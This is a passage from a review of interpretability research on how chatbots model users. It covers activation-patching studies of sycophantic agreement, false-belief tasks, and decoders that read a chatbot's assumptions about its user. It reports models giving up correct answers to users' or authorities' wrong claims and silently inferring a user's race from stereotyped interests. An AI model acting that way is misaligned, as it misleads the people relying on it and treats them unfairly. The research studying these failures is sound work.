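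The last layer is also a poor place to look for the user's expertise, since its activations mostly determine the next word, which here is a letter. Wang and colleagues did not train a probe, but one would very probably have found the expertise somewhere in the network, because the prompt states it outright and probes can detect education from less explicit text. Their results support the narrower claim that the models made little use of the user's expertise when choosing an answer.

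### "I believe" and "They believe"

In another version of the prompts, someone other than the user held the opinion, as in "A professor of computer science... and they believe...". At every level of expertise, all seven models agreed less with this person than with a user who said "I believe". Wang and colleagues report an average difference of 13.6 points, although their tables give about 16.

They interpret this as an effect of grammatical person, in which "I" makes a direct appeal and "they" creates distance. But the prompts also change who holds the belief. A network with a user model could treat the user's opinion differently from a stranger's, whatever the pronoun. To separate these readings, an experimenter could write, "My colleague told me, 'I believe the answer is B.'" The sentence contains "I believe", but the belief is the colleague's. The effect in base models gives some support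 to the reading based on wording, since in ordinary text a writer who has just said "I believe it's B" usually goes on to answer B. (Whether a model can represent a user's false belief without adopting it is a separate question.)

Expertise affected Llama's agreement more when the opinion came from a third person than when it came from the user. Llama agreed with 24% of opinions from third-person beginners, 38% from intermediates and 35% from experts. It could hardly have done this without registering expertise.

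In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) found much larger effects with medical exam questions. They added a hint of the form "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B", where B was wrong. Accuracy fell from roughly 60% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

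Joswin and colleagues suggest that Wang's descriptions, such as "able to work independently on common tasks", conveyed competence without the authority of a recognised profession. They also say that the expertise often didn't match the subject of the question, and that models may discount what users claim about themselves. Wang's third-person results fit this last suggestion.

They also tried to isolate authority as a direction in the activations. For each question, they subtracted the activation without a hint from the activation with the physician's hint. When they added this difference to the activation for the same question without the hint, 63–82% of the answers changed to the physician's. Adding the average difference over all questions had almost no effect, and they conclude that the network has no general "trust more" direction. But each question's difference also contains the letter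 that the physician named. Averaging over hints for A, B, C and D would largely cancel the letters, so the average might fail to produce the hinted answer even if it contained a signal for authority.

Users' claims about themselves sometimes do sway a model. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) varied the user's claimed standing across four levels: uncertain, confident, expert and authoritative. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct moved towards the user's wrong answer by about 16 points per level. However, these levels mix confidence with expertise, and "I'm not sure, but maybe B" is a weaker assertion than "B" even when the same person says both.

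### Following the opinion through the network

Wang and colleagues made Llama agree less often by patching in activations from a prompt without an opinion, but they did this at the last layer, where a patch may simply swap the answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that built the dashboard, looked at earlier layers in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, mainly with multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering, and compared three prompts for each question. In their example, the correct answer is D (helium), and B is hydrogen.

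- The *plain* prompt contains only the question and its options. The model answers D.
- The *deceptive* prompt adds a user's opinion, "I believe the answer is (B)". The model answers B.
- The *label-swapped* prompt contains no opinion but exchanges the two labels, so that helium is now B. The model answers B, correctly.

The last two prompts both change the answer from D to B, but only one contains an opinion. Comparing them separates how the model processes the opinion from how it ordinarily finds the right label.

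The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in the plain prompt and wrongly after an opinion. The model also had to keep choosing the correct answer when they swapped the labels or reordered the options. At least one of the three possible wrong opinions changed Llama's answer on 32.8% of the questions it demonstrably knew in this sense. This figure is a better estimate of how often an opinion overrides knowledge than Wang's rates, which include questions the models would have got wrong anyway.

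The next step was activation patching at the final position in the prompt, where the model is about to produce a letter. At one layer $l$ at a time, Chen and colleagues replaced the activation there with the one from the plain prompt. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for the plain answer, D, minus its score for B. The share of the original preference that the patch restores is

$$\bar{\Delta}(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}},$$

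where "target" means the deceptive or label-swapped prompt. If $\Delta$ is 4 in the plain prompt, −2 in the deceptive one and 1 after the patch, the patch has restored half of the preference.

In Llama, patching began to work at around layer 12 for deceptive prompts, but for label-swapped prompts it did almost nothing before layer 17 and then took effect abruptly. The user's opinion therefore reaches the final position several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and then biases that retrieval.

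Chen and colleagues used a *logit lens*, which converts the activation at each layer into the answer the network would give if it stopped there. It showed no clear preference for any option up to layer 16, so what arrives at layer 12 is not yet an answer.

### The heads that carry it

A transformer moves information between positions through components called *attention heads*. Llama has 1,024 of them. When Chen and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, they found a few in the early layers that mattered for deceptive prompts but not for label-swapped ones, and named them *opinion heads*. Probes could decode the user's wrong answer from the output of these heads much better than the correct one. The important heads from layer 17 onwards mattered for both kinds of prompt, and carried whichever answer the model was about to give.

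Replacing the output of four opinion heads with their output from the plain prompt reduced Llama's agreement from 100% to 13.5%. It started at 100% because the researchers had kept only the questions on which Llama agreed. In Mistral and Gemma, more heads contributed to the agreement, and replacing ten of them left it at 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma.

Switching a head off completely is a cruder intervention because it removes everything else the head does. Even so, switching off a single opinion head raised Llama's accuracy on deceptive prompts by up to 44 points and never reduced its accuracy on plain prompts by more than 6. In Mistral and Gemma, the largest gain from switching off one head was only 16 to 18 points.

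These results show that the heads carry the opinion and that the model's agreement depends on them. The results fit all three explanations, since the heads might be passing on a letter, a claim or something about the user.

### Opinions that never name the answer

The prompts in this experiment make it easy for the model to copy the user's answer. Each one ends with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", which repeats the user's words up to the answer letter.

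Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the letter in the user's opinion with a description that shared no content words with the option. Instead of naming B or hydrogen, the user said they believed the answer was "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". A network can't produce the letter B just by copying from this opinion, because it first has to work out which option fits the description. All three models adopted the user's opinion more often in this version than in the original. In Llama, eight of the ten most important early heads were the same in both versions.

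They also tested directly for heads that copy in this way and found seven in Llama, but none were among the ten main opinion heads.

Another test moved a head's output from one trivia question to an unrelated one. If the head carried the wrong answer itself, that answer should become more likely in the new question too. The late answer-retrieval heads had this effect, but the opinion heads' effect was only about a fifth as large. Chen and colleagues infer that the opinion heads carry a reference to the answer the user prefers, and that later layers look up the answer itself. The reference could equally be to "the answer this text asserts", because the two are always the same in these prompts.

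The position of a claim still has some influence. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) compared prompts that put an authority's wrong claim at the beginning with prompts that put it at the end. Agreement was higher with the claim at the end in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points.

### A claim that nobody makes

Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the base version of Llama. They gave both the base and chatbot versions the bare statement "The answer is (B)." instead of one using "I believe", because a base model has no settled convention that "I" means a user. Seven of the ten most important early heads were the same in both versions.

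This favours deference to assertions as an explanation, because these heads can pass on a claim that has no speaker, in a network that has never had a user. The comparison shows that the base model and the chatbot process the bare statement with many of the same heads, but it doesn't directly show that the chatbot also uses those heads for "I believe".

Training more than doubled the effect of the chatbot's ten strongest early heads compared with the same heads in the base model, but hardly changed the late answer-retrieval heads. People who rate answers may prefer agreement, and training on their ratings would then strengthen the model's response to stated opinions. That could make a chatbot more agreeable to everyone without giving it any estimate of what a particular user wants.

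### "Are you sure?"

Sometimes a user disagrees without proposing another answer. Chen and colleagues compared two reactions to a correct answer:

- "I don't think that's right. I believe the answer is (B)."
- "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

Both show that the user is dissatisfied. If a single internal state for "this user wants a different answer" made the model change its answer in both cases, the same heads should matter in both. In Llama, only four of the ten most important early heads were the same, and the correlation between the heads' effects in the two cases was only 0.27. Several of the heads that mattered only after "Are you sure?" carried the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues think that these heads suppress that answer, so the model gives another.

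This is inconclusive evidence against a single state behind all sycophantic agreement. The measurements cover only what reaches the final position. A state for the user's dissatisfaction could sit earlier in the text and send its effects through different heads, since "I believe the answer is (B)" has to convey which answer to give and "Are you sure?" only which one to drop. The overlap of four heads is also well above chance, since two random sets of ten from Llama's 544 heads before layer 17 would share about 0.2 heads on average.

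The finding also rests mainly on Llama, which changed 38.6% of its correct answers after "Are you sure?". Mistral changed 10.7%, again through a largely different set of heads. Gemma changed 0.8%, which left too few cases to analyse.

### The same claim from other sources

If a model defers to assertions, a claim should sway it about as much when someone other than the user makes it. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested this with 400 humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly and with high confidence. They measured what they call *yield*, the share of questions for which the activation at layer 25 is closer to the average for the wrong answer than to the average for the correct one. This is different from the rate of wrong answers.

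The model gave in 44% of the time when a user insisted on the wrong answer, and 76% of the time when the user's message quoted three other language models that argued for it. When the same arguments appeared in the model's own earlier turns, or as the output of a software tool, it gave in 98% of the time.

So the user was the least persuasive source for Llama. But these conditions differ in more than the speaker. The insistent user offers no arguments, says she has "no patience for incorrect answers" and mentions the correct option only to reject it. The other models each give two or three sentences of reasoning, followed by a remark that all three agree. Without that remark and the models' names, the same arguments produced a yield of only 36%. Padding the user's message with repetition to match the length of the quoted arguments barely changed its yield, so length does not explain the difference.

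Some shorter prompts allow a closer comparison because each contains a single sentence in favour of the wrong answer and no arguments. "The correct answer is B", which cites no source, had a yield of 64%, compared with 36% for a claim of widespread agreement and 30% for "Three models agree the answer is B". Copying may have raised the first figure, because the prompts ended with "The correct answer is (", which matches the wording of that claim. Kumarappan and Mujoo did not include the obvious comparison, a user who calmly says "I think the answer is B".

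The model also yielded to the insistent user more often on science questions that require calculation (66%) than on biology questions that mostly require recall (34%). Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that the model can check a claim more easily against a stored fact than against an answer it has to work out. A user presumably wants agreement equally in both subjects, so the difference fits deference to assertions better than catering to the user's wishes.

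The other chatbots did not all behave like Llama. The table gives the yield for each.

| Chatbot | Insistent user | Other models, quoted by the user | Other models, in the chatbot's own turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 75.8% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.5% | 87.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.4% | 15.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8% | 8.3% | 43.2% |

Gemma moved much further towards the insistent user than towards the three quoted models, even though the models gave reasons. Qwen resisted both, but resisted much less when the wrong answers appeared to be its own.

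### Which explanation fits which chatbot

Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B all followed opinions that never named the answer, so simple copying does not explain their agreement. Copying may still add to the effect when the prompt repeats the wording of the claim.

Deference to assertions is the best explanation for Llama, because many of the same heads carry a claim in its base version and other sources can sway it more than a user does. The evidence for Mistral also supports this explanation but is more limited, since Chen and colleagues compared only Llama with its base version. For both models, the explanation must also account for some assertions having more influence than others. A physician's opinion counts for more than a student's, and text in the model's own turns counts for more than text in the user's.

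Gemma is the most promising case for a user model, because an insistent user influenced it far more than the quoted models did. But the user was also far more aggressive than the quoted models, and a chatbot that catered to dissatisfied users should give in to "Are you sure?", which Gemma hardly ever did. Qwen2.5-7B gave in to the insistent user so rarely that there was little to explain, although it agreed with about 40% of the wrong opinions in Wang's experiment. No comparable experiment has tested any of these explanations on larger chatbots.

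None of the four main studies varied what the user wanted while keeping her opinion fixed. An experiment could follow "I think the answer is B" with either "I'd hate to be wrong about this" or "I'd hate to go on believing it if it's wrong". A chatbot that defers to assertions should agree about equally often in both cases, while one that models the user's wishes should correct her more often after the second. If a chatbot did correct her more often after the second, patching the early heads between the two prompts would show whether they carry her wish as well as her opinion.

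## Tracking what a character in a story believes

A chatbot has to distinguish what a mistaken user believes from what is true to correct her tactfully. Psychologists test this ability in children with stories, such as one in which Maxi puts some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out, and somebody moves it to a green one. Children are asked where Maxi will look when he comes back, and they start to give the right answer, the blue cupboard, at about four.

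This is a *false-belief task*, and it tests expectation in the strict sense, since Maxi expects to find the chocolate where it no longer is. Users have expectations like this too. If an update moves the export button in a spreadsheet program, a user who doesn't know about the change will look for it in the old menu. Researchers have mostly studied characters, though, because in a story they can specify exactly who saw what.

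### Old stories and new ones

Michal Kosinski found that GPT models solved standard false-belief tasks about as often as young children do, and he argued that the ability had emerged from training on language. Tomer Ullman replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He made small changes to Kosinski's stories that shouldn't trouble anyone who understands beliefs, and the models failed. In one altered story, a character looks at a container with a misleading label, but the container is transparent, so she can see what is in it.

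A model can fail such a story without being confused about beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the story about the transparent container bit by bit. They found that models often missed the common-sense fact that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. Success is also ambiguous because, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out, GPT-4's training data probably included the older tests.

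More recent models do better on altered stories, with some odd exceptions. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which all write out their reasoning before they answer. It used 14 new stories written on the same principles as Ullman's alterations. Each model scored between 9 and 10 out of 14, but Claude scored only 7 with its reasoning switched off.

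Most of the lost points came from the same four stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower had been in plain view on top of the chest, so he would notice that it was gone. De Haan and colleagues think that the change is trivial only to someone who can picture the scene. The test is tiny, but the example suggests that a familiar plot can still lead a model to give the usual answer when the details make it wrong.

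Some newer tests require models to act, not just answer questions. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examined whether models could plan and take actions that led someone to hold a particular belief. It reported that GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the false-belief tasks, compared with 55% for people and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and people was not significant. Claude 3.5 Haiku never succeeded.

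Even so, *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that leading models still perform worse than humans on harder tests with longer chains of events and more characters. It also examines what those tests measure. If a model stops making mistakes once it has a verified record of the story's events, it had trouble following the events, not working out what the characters believed.

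*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models and found that larger ones responded more to what a character would know. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found the same trend within a single family, Olmo2.

None of these scores shows how a model reaches its answer. According to *OmniToM* (2026), a model may answer correctly without tracking what each character believes.

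The first attempts to look inside language models used probes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang trained linear probes on the attention heads of two models with about 7 billion parameters for *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the probes could decode the protagonist's belief separately from that of the all-knowing reader, and steering the models along the probes' directions changed how well they did on the tasks. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) mention that Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) found the reader's view in the earliest layers and the protagonist's in intermediate ones. These studies located the information but didn't explain how a network computes Maxi's belief.

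### Bob, Carla and their drinks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model computes its answer from a story, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the sample story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the prompt's rules, a character has a belief about a container's contents only if he or she filled it or could watch someone fill it. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

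Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The network, which has 80 layers, finds the answer in four steps.

1. It tags each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, whatever their names. These tags sit at the names and containers in layers 20 to 34.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the tags "second character" and "second container" next to the tag "second drink". This happens in layers 33 to 38.
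3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their two tags travel to the final position, just before the answer. There the network compares them with the tags stored at each drink, finds the match at "coffee" and brings back the tag "second drink".
4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the final position holds only this tag. Between layers 52 and 56, the network uses it to fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these two lookups a *lookback*. It works like a cloakroom, where the attendant pins half of a numbered ticket to the coat and gives the owner the other half. This is useful because the network processes the story before the question, so it can label the drinks first and match the labels once the question appears.

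If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the tags are "first character" and "second container". Neither drink has that combination, so the right answer is "unknown".

### Transplanting a tag

Prakash and colleagues tested each step by activation patching, using 80 cases per test that the model had answered correctly. In the most convincing test, they wrote a second version of the story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is now the first drink. Then they copied the activation at the final position from this run into the run about beer and coffee.

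When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed from coffee to tea in all 80 cases, as it should if the activation already contains the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to beer, which is wrong in both runs. This result makes sense only if the transplanted activation represents "the first drink" and the network then looks up the first drink in the story it is reading. It is hard to see how a store of memorised answers could produce this.

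To test the binding, the researchers ran the story with its two sentences in the opposite order and transplanted the activations at the drinks into the original run. Each drink was still the same word but now had the tags for the other drink's place in the story, and the model answered with the wrong drink. Transplanting the tags at the names and containers had this effect only when the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise both copies of the tags changed together, and the model still answered with the right drink.

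Information about who can see whom adds another lookback. Suppose the story also includes a sentence stating that Bob can see Carla's actions but she cannot see his. Bob now has a belief about the cup, so the answer changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found that the network forms a tag for this relation in the sentence that states it, and later uses the tag to bring information about Carla to the question.

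They showed this by patching activations from a story in which the character in the question could watch the other character into a story in which he could not. Patching the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question worked after layer 31. In the layers between, only patching both worked, as we would expect if the network is matching two copies of a tag there. The lookup seems to bring back Carla's order tag, which would give Bob access to the drink stored under it, but we can't confirm this from stories with only two characters.

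The same steps appeared in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. All three chatbots are good at the task, and many smaller ones are not. The table shows the share of questions that each of five chatbots answered correctly.

| Chatbot | No character can watch another | The story says who can watch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95% | 72% |
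| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is used in much of the research on sycophancy, got most of the questions about visibility wrong. Even the three best chatbots did not succeed consistently when the stories had three characters and included statements about who could watch.

These stories also differ from the one about Maxi in that Bob doesn't know what is in the cup, whereas Maxi has a false belief about where the chocolate is. To study false beliefs, Prakash and colleagues used BigToM, an existing set of stories, and found similar steps at similar layers in Llama-3-70B, though they call this evidence preliminary. The tags occupied different parts of the activations than in the restaurant stories, so the network seems to use the same method in both but encode the tags differently.

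### Blue for Anna, red in reality

Steele and colleagues studied how models with 7 and 14 billion parameters handle characters' false beliefs. A typical text reads, "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Each text mentions two colours, and the order of the sentences varies, so a model can't succeed by repeating the only colour or the last one.

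They looked for small components of the activations that control the answer, and found one that stores the colour in questions about both belief and fact. When they found it using questions about Anna's belief, swapping it also changed the answers to questions about reality, with roughly 90% of the effect it had on the belief questions.

The distinction depends on another component, at the end of the question, which selects whose colour the network reads out. Steele and colleagues transplanted this component from a text about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour. Questions that would have got the answer "red" then always got "blue", Anna's colour, rather than the colour from the other text. They also removed the component from OLMo-2-7B while it processed ordinary text. Correct answers about Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random component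 of the same size made almost no difference. This shows that the network relies on the component in normal use. The steering experiments on age, gender and class did not establish this kind of reliance.

A probe alone would have been misleading here. At the word for the colour, a probe could classify with perfect accuracy whether the clause was about belief or reality, but the component that stores the colour does not encode that distinction.

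### A model of a mind, or bookkeeping?

By the criterion that many cues should produce one state, which should in turn affect many responses, these models do fairly well on cues. A story can state what Anna believes, or it can say only that she saw Ben paint the cup blue and did not see anyone repaint it. Steele and colleagues found that the models represent the colour in largely the same component either way. In base models, a component identified using one kind of story had 74–97% of its full effect in the other kind. When they changed only which painter a character had seen, the belief that Qwen2.5-7B attributed to her changed in 99% of cases. In the chatbot version of Qwen2.5-7B, the component that selects Anna's view also worked when the story said that she "reckons" or "is convinced".

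There is a good case that this is a model of a mind. To answer "blue", the network has to retain a colour that is false according to the text, attribute it to one person and keep it out of its answers about the real cup. It can infer that colour from what she saw. The tags don't depend on particular names or drinks, so the network isn't repeating a story from its training data. It is not obvious what tracking a belief would require beyond keeping a record of who believes what, updating it according to what each person has seen, and using it to determine the answer.

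The case for bookkeeping is that the same mechanism also works where there are no minds. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes order tags and lookbacks as the usual way models remember which things go together. It also found that models work out what is in a box when asked, instead of updating a record as the story goes on. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found the same storage and selection for paintings, memories and hypothetical situations. For example, a flower can be red in reality and purple in a portrait, which has no beliefs. Prakash and colleagues' prompt also explains how beliefs depend on observation, so the network could be applying a stated rule without any concept of seeing, much as a sceptic would say of a chimpanzee.

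Shared machinery doesn't settle the question, because people might also use general-purpose memory to track what their friends know. A better reason for doubt is that the model only names a drink or a colour in both studies. Steele and colleagues say their stories don't test whether it can predict actions from beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that models that correctly state what someone believes don't always behave in line with that prediction.

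A wider test would be easy to write. Suppose that Carla, who didn't see Bob fill the bottle, hands it to a customer and tells him it is lemonade. The test could ask whether she is lying, whether she will be surprised when the customer complains, and whether she would give some to a child. Patching the sentence about visibility so that she did see Bob should change all three answers. If it changes only the answers to questions that contain the word "believe", the network is good at looking up information in the text but doesn't have much of a model of Carla.

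One could also replace Bob and Carla with two stock databases, one of which receives copies of the other's entries. If the visibility lookback works just as well for the databases, it isn't specific to seeing. Until someone runs such tests, "bookkeeping" is the safer description, as long as it includes keeping track of who has access to what.

### From Mary to the person typing

A user differs from Carla in ways that matter to this mechanism. The story names Carla and states what she could observe. A user may never mention herself, so there may be no name to carry her tag, though the marker that opens the user's turn might carry it instead. She also can't point out her own false beliefs. A narrator can say that Anna believes the cup is blue although it is red, but Anna can't say this about herself, because once she knows the cup is red she no longer believes it is blue. The chatbot has to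 detect a user's mistake from its own knowledge or from something else in the conversation.

In a 2025 study, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek. To compare first-person beliefs with beliefs ascribed to others, they included some questions that stated a belief held by the user ("I believe that...") and some that stated a belief held by another person ("Mary believes that..."). The table shows how much worse the models were at acknowledging false beliefs than true ones, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025).

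| Models | "I believe that..." | "Mary believes that..." |
|---|---|---|
| Released before GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o and later | 34.3% | 1.6% |

The newer models handled Mary's false beliefs almost as well as her true ones, but they still had great difficulty with the user's false beliefs. Compared with the older models, the drop from true to false beliefs was about 14 points smaller for Mary but only about 4 points smaller for the user, so whatever improved the models' handling of characters helped little with the user.

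The newer models' errors can't have come from misunderstanding the word "believe" or getting the facts wrong, since the models would then have done badly on Mary too. Nature Asia reports that the models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging her belief. Training may have taught chatbots to correct false statements that people make to them, and Mary isn't in the conversation to be corrected. If so, a chatbot could represent the user's belief accurately and still correct it instead of answering her question, like the chatbots that registered a wish for praise but offered tips anyway. Alternatively, the chatbot may keep no separate record of what the user believes and treat her statement as one more claim about the world.

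The chatbots in this study answered questions about the user's belief with the fact. A sycophantic chatbot makes the reverse mistake, answering a question about the world with the user's belief. Both mistakes could occur in a network that stores the belief and the fact but selects the wrong one, or equally in a network that never separates the two when the belief is the user's.

GPT-4o is now more than two years old, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the chatbots of 2026. Their better results on stories are a poor guide to how they would do in that comparison, because the newer models in this study already handled Mary's beliefs well. Skill with characters shows that a network can distinguish a belief from a fact, which removes lack of capacity as a good reason to doubt that large chatbots could model their users' beliefs, but it isn't evidence that they do.

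A fairer test would not force the chatbot to choose between acknowledging a belief and correcting it. The test could use an office assistant that can read the company's files and messages. In the morning, two users each save a budget in the same folder. At noon, a colleague moves both files to the archive but tells only one of the users. Both users then ask the assistant to remind them at five o'clock to print the budget. If the assistant tracks what each user knows, it should mention the archive to the one who wasn't told and could reasonably leave it out for the other. Researchers could then remove the component that selects a character's view, as Steele and colleagues did for Anna. If the assistant stopped mentioning the archive to the uninformed user but could still say where the file was, it would probably be using the same mechanism for users as for characters.

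## Extracting the user model and rewriting it

Two research groups have tried to recover a chatbot's whole model of its user, rather than one attribute at a time, and to test what they recovered by editing it. Researchers trained most earlier probes on true facts about the user. But a chatbot's user model can be wrong, so a method for recovering it should capture what the chatbot assumes about the user, including its mistakes.

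### What a chatbot assumes when nobody asks

Asking a chatbot what it assumes about a user may not reveal an assumption that shapes its other replies. *Reading Between the Prompts*, by Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, tested this with 14,000 template-generated conversations in which simulated users talked to Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Some users never stated their race but mentioned things that people associate with a racial group, such as miso soup. When these users asked "What is my race?", the chatbots named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Yet a probe on Gemma's activations classified users with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% for users with neutral interests. After one such conversation, the user asked Llama for a story about a festival from her own culture, and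 Llama described Korean street food and K-pop.

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce (2025) use indirect requests like this one to define what a chatbot assumes about a user. They add a follow-up question to a conversation, such as where to renew a driving licence, and let the chatbot reply. If it names an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan. GPT-4.1-mini judges which assumption each reply reflects, and the average of these judgements over several replies is the chatbot's *revealed belief*.

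A revealed belief shows up in ordinary answers and can be wrong about the user. But a learned habit of writing about Japan after any mention of Tokyo could produce the same answers.

The follow-up question can also distort the result. Viégas and Wattenberg recommended that users ask a chatbot for a third-person story about themselves to see which pronoun it uses. When Choi and colleagues tried this after real conversations, the Llama-3.1 chatbots made the main character female almost every time, whoever the user was. They found only two requests that worked for gender in the 8B version, a Wikipedia-style information box about the user and an obituary, and none for the 70B version or for other attributes.

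### A decoder that answers questions

To read these beliefs from activations, Choi and colleagues used a method from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024). It trains a copy of the chatbot, called the *decoder*, to correctly answer plain-English questions about the original chatbot's activations, which the decoder receives in place of text before each question. For example, the original chatbot might get an instruction to talk like a pirate, followed by the question "What color is the sky?" The decoder receives the activations from that question and learns to answer "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate".

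Pan and colleagues often withhold the instruction's activations from the decoder, because it could otherwise read the instruction from them. The activations at later words still contain traces of the instruction, since a transformer computes them partly from earlier text. Unlike a probe, which can only sort users into the categories it learned, one decoder can answer questions on any topic.

Choi and colleagues trained their decoders on 80 user attributes, such as how often someone exercises. In each example, a background instruction told the chatbot about the user ("You're conversing with someone who fits in exercise a few times each month"), and the user then asked a question where this mattered, such as how many calories to eat. They kept an example only if the reply fitted the instruction, and did so more clearly than a reply given without the instruction. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only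 78,964 of 399,232 examples passed. In the other four-fifths or so, the chatbot's reply didn't clearly reflect what the instruction said about the user, although some of the questions may have given it little reason to.

Stronger models wrote questions and answers about the remaining examples. The decoder received activations $h$ only from the user's message, and training raised the probability $p(r \mid h, q)$ of the correct response $r$ to each question $q$. The decoder thus learned to report the assumptions behind the chatbot's upcoming reply.

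### Is it better than asking?

The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had also filled in a survey about themselves. With the 8B chatbot, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, while asking the chatbot directly gave the correct answer 56% of the time. The decoder matched the chatbot's revealed belief 73% of the time, and it predicted revealed beliefs better than a linear probe trained on the users' actual gender.

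A method that recovers what a chatbot assumes should show this pattern. It could help diagnose cases like that of the woman whose dashboard took her for a man after she wrote that she owned no dresses. If the chatbot also wrote her obituary as a man's, the mistake was in the chatbot and not only in the probe.

The decoder's margin over direct questioning was larger for the 70B chatbot. The decoder identified gender 47% of the time, while asking worked 26% of the time in free form and 6% as multiple choice. Since 6% is far worse than guessing, the chatbot must usually have avoided the two common answers. And 47% is no better than one would expect from guessing between them. The margin was larger because the decoder gave a gender when the chatbot avoided naming one, but these scores don't show that the decoder identifies gender well. For less sensitive attributes, asking often worked about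 as well as decoding.

Choi and colleagues tested whether the decoder could handle new attributes by training some decoders without six of the attributes, including gender, age group and marital status. These decoders mostly did at least as well as asking the chatbot a free-form question, but they did worse on a set of invented self-descriptions that hinted at the user's country, occupation or religion.

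Decoders that did learn the six attributes performed better on new kinds of conversation than linear probes trained on the same examples. But the decoders read activations from the user's whole message, while each probe read only the last five positions of the input. *Activation Oracles* (2025) criticises such comparisons as narrow, because decoders trained on user attributes are mostly tested on more user attributes.

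### Reading the chatbot or reading the text

A decoder is itself a language model, so it might work out the user's words from the activations and then make its own guess about the user. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using decoders trained on the LatentQA data. They asked factual questions, such as the currency of a country, and compared each decoder with a copy of the same chatbot without that training, which saw only the original text. With Llama-3.1-8B, both answered 64% of the questions correctly. With Ministral-8B, the copy that read the text answered 68% correctly and the decoder 61%.

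Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from layer 15 of Llama. When an ordinary copy of Llama read these imperfect reconstructions, it matched or beat the decoder on four of six sets of questions.

In their most informative experiment, they taught a Llama model facts about invented people, then gave its activations to a decoder that hadn't been taught them. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, the decoder identified the country of origin 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that a name no longer suggested the right country, it succeeded 3% of the time, so it had apparently been inferring the country from the name.

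Pan and colleagues had acknowledged that a decoder might make things up, but argued that such a decoder couldn't do so well on tests of reading. These results weaken that argument, because a decoder can do well by guessing from the text. Li and colleagues didn't test the Transluce decoder, so it may not work this way. But Choi and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on the more general LatentQA data was almost perfect on their invented self-descriptions. One of these mentions a daily bowl of kimchi jjigae, from which almost any reader would guess that the writer is Korean.

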